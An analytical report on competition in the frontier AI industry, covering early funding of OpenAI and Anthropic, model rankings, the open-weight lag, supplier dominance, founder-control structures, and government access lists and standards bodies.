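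The dates make Langlois's argument less certain. AT&T's Bell Labs shared its transistor technology with 35 paying companies in 1952, four years before a legal settlement obliged it to license its patents. Langlois takes this as proof that AT&T wanted to share, but the government had already sued the company in 1949. IBM likewise launched its personal computer in 1981, while defending a case that the government had begun in 1969 and dropped in January 1982. Nobody can rerun these decisions without the lawsuits, so the claim that the companies would have made them anyway is as hard to prove as the claim that a neglected technology would have won.

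The break-up of AT&T is the clearest case of the state making a difference, although Langlois calls it deregulation rather than antitrust. New firms such as MCI could carry calls by microwave, but they needed regulators and courts to let them compete. Regulation had also helped AT&T hold its position for decades. The telephone is one of only four categories in which Golder and Tellis found the pioneer still leading.

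Government purchasing did more to create the computer market than to make it competitive. The first computer customers of both Remington Rand and IBM were parts of the US government, so government orders supported both the early leader and the company that replaced it. Langlois notes that IBM's lasting advantage came from its commercial customers. Public research had a clearer effect on competition in the 1990s. The internet grew out of a network funded by the US Defense Department, and the World Wide Web came from CERN, a European public laboratory. Because no company owned the basic standards, Microsoft did not control what people reached through its browser even after it won the browser market.

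Governments can also move a lead somewhere they did not intend. In a 1958 settlement, the American electronics company RCA agreed to put its patents into a pool that domestic companies could use for free. RCA responded by licensing its technology abroad, where it could still charge, and by 1960 about 80% of its royalties came from Japan. Langlois argues that this helped build up Japanese competitors, much as American policy strengthened a foreign industry in the case of EUV lithography.

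Comparing Japan and the United States cannot show how much antitrust mattered, because the countries differed in many other ways. Sutton's figures suggest that Japanese manufacturing was less rigid than Frey's account might imply, since leaders lost their places nearly as often as they would have by chance. But those industries made physical products, and Frey's argument is about the move to software.

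### Which leads last longest

In Golder and Tellis's data, 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods such as appliances and computers, where technology changes faster, compared with 28% in products like soap and canned fruit. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* offers a game-theoretic explanation. In its model, a pioneer gains by occupying the best position in a market where customers' tastes differ, but later entrants can use newer technology. The pattern does not extend to early leaders, which kept their lead in 11 of 18 durable categories and 8 of 18 others, a difference small enough to be chance.

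Among Japanese manufacturers from 1975, leaders tended to last longer in industries that needed a lot of capital and in legal cartels. They tended to lose their lead sooner where companies spent heavily on research, demand fluctuated or imports were high. Frontier AI needs enormous amounts of both capital and research, so these patterns give conflicting predictions about how long its leaders will last. Rapid technical change, one of Suarez and Lanzolla's conditions, should make a lead less secure unless the leader's own AI produces the change.

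The AI industry is too young to show which effect is stronger. ChatGPT created a mass market for language models in November 2022, about four years ago, and the leading AI lab has already changed. Even if one lab had led throughout, that would have been only weak evidence. In Sutton's data, 37 of the 45 leaders were still ahead of their nearest rival after four years, almost exactly as many as chance predicts. A leader with a 5% risk of losing its place each year has an 81% chance of lasting four years, compared with 41% for a leader with a 20% risk. Four years in the lead would therefore be only twice as likely for the first leader as for the second, although the first would typically last about 14 years and the second about three.

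The supply chain's other layers have longer records, but each is only one case. The cases are not independent, because the same boom in AI spending has helped the leaders in cloud computing, chip design and chip manufacturing.

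## Early funding and turnover among AI labs

Anthropic was less than two years old when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it now builds the highest-ranked model. Its rise is the best evidence that an early lead among AI labs can be lost. But Anthropic and its rivals all depended on a few investors at times when little other money was available. Court cases have made public some of the emails and memos behind those investments, making it possible to judge how easily each decision could have gone differently.

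### Google buys DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London lab founded in 2010, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also discussed buying it, and Elon Musk tried to organise a rival offer, so DeepMind could easily have ended up elsewhere. Google would still have had a strong lab, because it had started Google Brain in 2011, and people from that team helped design the Transformer.

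The purchase may have mattered most because it provoked competition. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. According to an email quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk wanted the founders to announce far more than the $100 million they had planned to raise, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Google's early advantage therefore helped bring in a competitor, which is consistent with the theory of market correction.

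### OpenAI's pledges and Musk's departure

OpenAI began as a non-profit with an announced commitment of $1 billion. Musk had promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI (2024) disclosed that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Together, these came to about a seventh of the announced sum.

In late 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise more money. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by TipRanks, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and he withheld funding during the negotiations. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operating costs. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI said that he was leaving to avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI and that he would continue to donate.

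During the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman said the company had "an extremely short runway of cash" after the donations stopped, according to the trial notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The notes also say that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, against a target of $100 million. The donors included Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

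The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Altman had an interest in making Musk look unreliable, but the amounts support his account. Without Hoffman's money, OpenAI might well have shrunk or closed before it built anything that investors wanted. If Musk had won control instead, it would probably have had more money, but some of the people who later built its models might have left. This is one of the clearest early contingencies in the industry, because a few people's decisions over a few months could have ended the lab that went on to release ChatGPT.

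### Microsoft chooses OpenAI

Microsoft's executives took more than a year to decide whether to invest in OpenAI. In 2018 they worried that OpenAI might take its business to Amazon, according to Windows Central. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later admitted he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI's and DeepMind's work on games. Bill Gates opposed investing and thought the money would be wasted.

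Scott's opinion changed when OpenAI turned to language. In a 2019 email, he told Gates and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress (Confino 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). According to The Decoder, he thought Microsoft was several years behind in machine learning and named OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as the competition. According to GeekWire, Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked the board that June to approve $1 billion for OpenAI, warning that Google had used its own computing infrastructure to pull ahead.

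If Gates had persuaded the others, OpenAI would probably have found another backer. It was already raising $500 million that spring, and Microsoft feared that it would turn to Amazon, which had donated to it. The decision therefore mattered more to Microsoft than to OpenAI. It determined which cloud company would supply the lab that made ChatGPT, and without the deal Microsoft might have spent years trying to catch up alone.

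OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on a cluster that Microsoft provided, and a year's delay in getting the cluster might still have let another lab release the first popular chatbot. Microsoft's hold on OpenAI was also temporary. In 2026 OpenAI made a $50 billion deal with Amazon after all, and Microsoft reportedly considered suing over it.

### Anthropic, FTX and the cloud companies

Several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Its first investors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Tallinn had donated to OpenAI in 2018, so the same small circle of people supported both labs when they were short of money.

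FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, most of the money the company had raised by then. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. Anthropic did not have to return the money. The bankruptcy estate held roughly 8% of the company and sold shares to institutional investors for a reported $884 million in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

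If FTX had been run honestly, it might never have had $500 million to invest in Anthropic, which had no product at the time. Without that money, Anthropic would have had to manage on about $200 million until the end of 2022, and might have trained its first models later or sold a larger stake to a cloud company. It is less likely that Anthropic would have disappeared, since Google invested about $300 million within months of FTX's collapse and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023. By then, ChatGPT had shown that language models could attract a mass market, and Microsoft already had a stake in OpenAI, the leading lab.

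Amazon and Google have earned far more from Anthropic shares than FTX's creditors did. Amazon made its early investments as loans it could convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic went public at $83 a share in November 2026. By then, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion in a private sale alongside the IPO, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

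Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic look much less accidental than the earlier ones, because several rich companies wanted a stake in a lab and few good labs were available. If Amazon had declined, Anthropic could have gone to other investors, though perhaps on worse terms. Luck mattered most early on, when almost nobody else was willing to fund a lab. In 2017 one donor's change of mind put OpenAI's survival in doubt, but by 2023 a lab with a good model could replace a lost investor within months.

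The early grants to small businesses that Howell studied likewise helped most where money was hard to raise. Later funding for labs can depend on revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a lab that loses customers could also lose funding.

### The leading labs in 2019, 2023 and 2026

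Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came next, ahead of another Anthropic model. No such ranking existed in 2019, so the first column of ranks below relies on Scott's list of competitors that year.

| Lab | Founded | First large backer | 2019 | Early 2023 | November 2026 |
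|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind (merged in 2023) | 2011 and 2010 | Google | Leading group | Behind OpenAI | Third |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Musk, Hoffman and other donors, then Microsoft | Leading group | First | Second |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Tallinn and others, then FTX | Did not exist | Behind OpenAI | First |

The order has changed, but no leading company from 2019 has dropped out of the top three. The only newcomer is Anthropic, whose founders gained experience at OpenAI. This turnover is milder than when makers of personal computers replaced mainframe makers. It suggests that experience in a leading lab has been harder to replace than money, and that people have taken that experience with them when they left.

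Founding dates and early money do not predict the labs' current ranking. Anthropic, the newest of these labs, is first, and it got there with less capital than OpenAI, which is second. Altman said OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in total, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, while Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing. Meta started its AI research lab in 2013 and has had far more money than either, but none of the four highest-ranked models in November was Meta's.

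The leading labs' scores have also been close. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was two points ahead of Anthropic's best model. In September Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. On a revised version of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later OpenAI's next model gained five points and was still second. The top rankings have changed faster among AI labs than in the Japanese manufacturing industries Sutton studied.

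However, a lab can lose first place on an index of test scores for a few weeks without losing many customers. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. When the same three or four companies keep overtaking one another, the market is competitive for customers but may still be hard for anyone else to enter.

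### How far behind the others are

Open-weight models offer the easiest way to measure how far other labs trail the top three, since most come from those other labs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

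| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Amazon | 175 |

The lag has no obvious trend. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extrapolated an earlier narrowing to predict that open-weight models would reach the frontier on that day. Raschka's calculation for the same day gave a three-month gap. But nobody has pulled away either. A follower that stays three months behind for more than two years, while capability rises many times over, must be improving about as fast as the leaders.

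Three months is probably an underestimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' older index when it came out, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It was three points behind the leader. Days later, Artificial Analysis introduced an index that relies more on private questions, and the gap grew to 12 points. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. The private results are a better guide because labs can train on public tests, deliberately or not. Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka also points out that closed labs may reach a score with private models well before they release one.

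AI labs may differ more in how many users they can serve than in how capable their models are. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights was one way around the shortage, since other companies could then run the model on their own machines. Moonshot gave up some revenue to gain customers it could not have served itself.

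The leaders' training methods may also put followers at a disadvantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will gain an advantage by learning directly from users' feedback, which a developer cannot easily collect when its model runs on other people's computers. It also predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated work. If both predictions are right, the top labs would keep the most demanding customers and lose many of the others.

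### The companies underneath

The firms that supply the labs have changed much less. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already the largest Western cloud companies in 2019. Nvidia was already the main supplier of chips for training AI, although its data-centre business brought in only about $3 billion in the year to January 2020, compared with $107.6 billion in one quarter of 2026. TSMC and ASML already held their current positions. The biggest owners of AI compute have increased their share since early 2024.

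There has been limited entry by newer suppliers of compute, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX. Nvidia's most serious challengers are Google and Amazon, two of its largest customers, which design their own chips and rent them to Anthropic. Even this competition comes mostly from companies that were already powerful in another layer of the industry.

The suppliers are also well protected if the labs' ranking changes, because they have invested in several labs. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory maker Micron bought Anthropic shares in the same $26 billion private sale as Google. Microsoft, which has a much larger stake in OpenAI, now owns part of both top labs.

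Anthropic pays part of its capital back to two of its investors, Google and Amazon, to rent computers. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, that is about $27 billion a year, or roughly 40% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter. The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. These sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 44% in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic has come to depend more on the cloud companies for customers even as it has found more places to rent computers.

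Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the two companies cannot direct it as ordinary large shareholders could. They can still influence it through supply and prices. Anthropic told investors that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

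### Control written to last

Anthropic's founders have tried to permanently settle who decides what the company does. In its 2023 design, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its trustees hold this power to serve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The Trust now elects a majority of the board through a single special share with no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

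Shortly before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a second arrangement, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under it, the seven co-founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the Trust picks. Each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own fewer shares than Amazon. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity but would keep the vote after doing so. If most of them cannot agree, the special share's votes are cast the same way as the public's.

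The founders lose control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share, so five of the seven would have to leave. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, this would take about 21 years on average. With a 10% chance, it would take about ten. The arrangement could therefore last for decades, but only if the founders stay on good terms and in good health.

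The Trust's power has no such end date, but others can remove it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Fortune (2026) noted that, under the company's rules before the new shares existed, a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. The Trust is therefore less secure against the people it is supposed to check than against outsiders.

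OpenAI's history gives reason to doubt that such rules survive a need for money. It began as a non-profit, added a capped-profit company in 2019, and in October 2025 turned that company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under the 2025 terms, agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the non-profit kept about 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint its directors, while Microsoft received about 27% of the shares. A critic quoted by Fortune said they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

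Even if a lab's voting rules never changed, they would lock in who controls the lab, not its place in the industry. The founders could keep their 50.1% of the votes for 20 years while the company fell to tenth place. The rules affect the structure of frontier AI mainly by preventing a competitor or an unhappy investor from buying a struggling lab and replacing its managers, which is a common form of market correction.

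### The listing and the fall in AI shares

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, two weeks after the Nasdaq Composite index had fallen 5.5% in a day. Investors were worried about the returns on AI spending and how companies would pay for it. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a listing. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to the Associated Press, then fell below the $83 offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported.

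The listing suggests that a leading lab can raise money even in a bad month for the stock market. With the private sale and the $131 billion it already had, Anthropic would hold about $238 billion, enough to keep going for years if investors lost interest in AI. A smaller lab planning to raise money that month might have had to wait or accept much worse terms. A general fall in share prices can therefore strengthen an early leader, because it already has its cash.

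But Anthropic's cash would cover less than half of its compute commitments, even on Forlini's lower estimate, and the company must pay much of that total whether or not customers want its models. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Broadcom has lent up to $42 billion towards Anthropic's chip costs, with 9% interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If revenue fell sharply, such debts would turn early capital from a protection into a burden, while a rival that had committed less could rent the surplus computers cheaply.

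An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. No leading lab has failed to raise money and no major supplier has lost its position, so the fall has not yet tested how durable their leads are. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and Nvidia could lose half of its value while still selling most of the world's AI chips. The collapse of FTX was in some ways a harder test. Anthropic lost its largest backer when it had no product to sell, but it found new investors within months.

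### Lock-in or market correction?

The strongest case for lock-in concerns the suppliers. Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in early 2024 that a handful of firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that AI needs. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, she argues that these firms also shaped the research itself for over a decade, including what counts as progress, and so favoured ever larger models that only they could supply. On this reading, Anthropic's success changed little that matters. To overtake OpenAI, it had to rent cloud infrastructure from Amazon and Google, give them more than a quarter of its shares and sell nearly half of its product through cloud companies. A new lab would have to make a similar bargain, so the same few firms would profit whichever lab won.

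The strongest case that markets can correct early advantages begins with the labs. DeepMind had the richest parent, OpenAI had the first mass-market product, and Meta had more money than either lab, but Anthropic, founded in 2021, overtook all of them. Moonshot, which is even younger, is only a few months behind despite American limits on chip sales to China. Investors funded each of these challengers because they expected to profit from a rival to the leader. Suppliers have had to compete too. Amazon and Google both spent billions to win Anthropic as a customer, and two of the biggest buyers of Nvidia's chips now make their own.

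For the labs, the second case is better supported so far. Early funding decided whether OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic survived long enough to compete, but not which of them would lead. For the cloud providers and chip designers, the first case fits the past seven years of stability, though early accidents are harder to find in their history. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already large and rich before anyone built a frontier model, and Google became independent in chips through its own long investment, so their position may be durable without having come from early accidents.

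The argument for lock-in would be much weaker if a lab reached first place without capital or compute from any of the companies that now dominate their supply. Google DeepMind would not count, because its parent is one of those companies. A Chinese lab using Chinese chips could count, as could Anthropic if its own data centres eventually let it stop renting compute. The argument for market correction would be weaker if open-weight models fell further behind for several releases in a row, or if AI-assisted research allowed one lab to stay clearly ahead for years. Neither has happened yet, and the rankings of the top labs have changed too recently to show whether the next newcomer will have the same opportunities as Anthropic did.

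## Consortium membership and access lists in AI

In June 2026, OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, was ready for general release, but at the US government's request the company released it first to a small group of approved organisations. Companies that want early access to the best AI, or a say in the rules for it, may now need to be on an approved list.

Most of these lists and consortia are less than a year old, so it is too early to observe their lasting effects. But the EUV consortium, which admitted ASML and kept out Nikon and Canon, suggests that membership can matter long after a group has closed.

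### Who gets the strongest models first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The company gave it to a group it had picked, the members of Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it. The aim was to let members fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The announced members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

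The choice made sense for security, because a flaw in Microsoft's or Amazon's software can affect millions of people. It also let companies that already dominated cloud computing and chip design use the model first.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's general-purpose model, and Anthropic had to withdraw them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. Within hours, Anthropic announced that the Trump administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

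*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), a July article, reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. It was based on CNBC's reporting, which relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be literally true if officials only make requests and the labs always agree.

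By September companies were competing for places in a "trusted partner" programme that gives members the most advanced models before the public gets them, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The administration had published no rules for admitting or removing members. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president could secretly admit one party's national committee before an election and refuse the other's. Nobody has reported such a case.

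The value of a place on an access list depends on how long each preview lasts. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a company that gets every new model 30 days early will on average use AI that can complete tasks about 21% longer than its competitors' AI can. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 12 days, and previews of that length would give an advantage of about 8%. Mythos was still restricted 80 days after its announcement. If every model stayed restricted that long, the advantage would be about 66%.

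### A review framework that few people have seen

The government's role rests on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. According to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, Trump had planned to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", raised concerns. The present arrangement might have been different if Sacks had not raised them that day.

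The executive order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary review. Developers might have to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to share early models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

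*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and showed it to selected companies, but generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks. The companies with access to the details include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. In September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text. The White House still had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether labs could still share their models with foreign governments.

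The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, but critics on both left and right say the government has created one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress agrees, while accepting that the restrictions on Mythos may have been justified. They point out that OpenAI accepted a request it disliked two weeks after the government restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). If a lab declined the review and released a model anyway, the outcome would show how voluntary the system is.

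### Groups that write the rules

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and agree on good practice. They opened it to companies that develop frontier models, show a commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). By April 2026 it included every major frontier lab except xAI, according to Lawfare. Members can leave at any time, and the Forum has no legal power.

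A more powerful body may follow. In April Mark Thomas proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that US stockbrokers must join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. By July Google and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had endorsed the idea (Thomas, 2026). The White House drafted an order to create a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. These details come from The Information's sources, as retold in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026).

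The three labs now plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would set standards for incident reports, support outside testing before release, accredit auditors and decide which models are capable enough to need assessment. By late September, the planners had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached all of them. They also had not settled the membership rules or how to divide testing with CAISI. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first assessments but could come under the standards later, 李 writes. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have little part in writing the standards.

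Trump chose the members of another group by inviting them to lunch. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that on 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls and independent audits. The commitment appears to approve regular meetings on safety standards, which the labs had feared would count as collusion under antitrust law. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) calls this "a soft antitrust waiver". But the morning after the signing, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, disclosed an investigation into several signatories. Officials could therefore threaten antitrust enforcement only against coordination they dislike.

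Outsiders can form their own groups. An alliance for sharing reports of AI security incidents started on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, including Intel, Visa and BlackRock, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. The alliance cannot give its members early access to Mythos.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block created the Agentic AI Foundation to develop open standards for AI agents, and transferred some of their technology to it. Its first members included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards*. Because the standards are open, developers outside the foundation can use them.

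Stargate is a private investment partnership that SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX announced in January 2025, with plans to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. The founders chose one another and brought in Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia as technology partners. Stargate helps OpenAI get computers, but a lab with enough money can do so without belonging to it, as Anthropic has by leasing data centres.

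### Reasons to keep the groups small

Security is the best argument for restricting access. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders most if they can use it before attackers do, and every additional user increases the chance of a leak or theft. Officials also have a reason to keep parts of their test secret, because labs could train their models to pass a published version.

Small groups can also act faster. Thomas proposed a FINRA-style body in April, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering who might run one, while the government's version had stalled. But the three companies moved quickly partly because those that disagreed were not involved, so some of that disagreement may return when SAFA tries to apply its rules to Meta.

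Few companies have models that need this kind of review. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of the rest, and these three know the most about how frontier models fail. This is a good reason to have them design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone which competitors must take them or what happens to a developer that fails.

None of these arguments requires the government to hide the membership criteria. A hospital or software company could know how to apply for early access without learning anything useful for an attack.

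### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, for instance by writing rules that only they can afford to follow. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology made this charge against the secret framework. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but asked it to publish the standards, structure and operating details.

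The most likely harm is to planning. A small lab that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its next model will cross it, so it cannot promise customers a launch date, while its larger competitors can. The letter gives no example of a small lab that lost business this way, and in the known cases the government has delayed Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders. Secrecy could therefore entrench large labs, but so far it has mainly hurt them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warned in August that Washington may be choosing who gets a head start.

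In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require frontier labs to assess risks and admit outside evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford to comply more easily than a startup could.

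However, Anthropic could lose much of its lead during the wait, depending on which labs Amodei's plan covers. By Raschka's measure, that lead is only about three months over the best open-weight model. If only the leaders had to wait 90 days, followers could close a large part of the gap, though not all of it, because the leaders could continue their research with older models. If every lab had to wait after reaching the same capability, the leaders would stay the same number of months ahead.

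New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reported in November. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Startups below the threshold avoid the cost of these duties while they try to catch up. Safety rules therefore need not favour incumbents, although this does not refute Sacks's objection to Amodei's separate proposal.

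A threshold based on capability, unlike one based on revenue, can cover a lab with a strong model and no revenue. If regulators fixed the threshold at the level of today's best models, open-weight developers would probably cross it within a year, since they trail by less than that even on private tests. If the threshold rose with the frontier, they might never cross it. Access lists are a particular problem for open-weight developers. A closed lab can start with 50 approved customers and add more, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. A rule that required gradual release would therefore suit Anthropic's business much better than Moonshot's.

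### Which memberships could last

These are forecasts based on how each group works, since none has existed long enough to show whether its effects persist.

| Group | What could make membership last | What could end it or make it worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing and Daybreak | Labs offer each new model to the same partners first | General release, or an equally good public model |
| Trusted-partner programme | Officials keep reusing the list | A new president, a court ruling or open admission |
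| Review framework | Congress gives it legal force | A new president, or labs that refuse to take part |
| SAFA | A law requires membership, or customers demand its audits | Major developers ignore it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members keep finding the discussions useful | Members leave, or SAFA replaces it |
| White House commitment | The government makes it binding | Antitrust action, or a signatory that withdraws |
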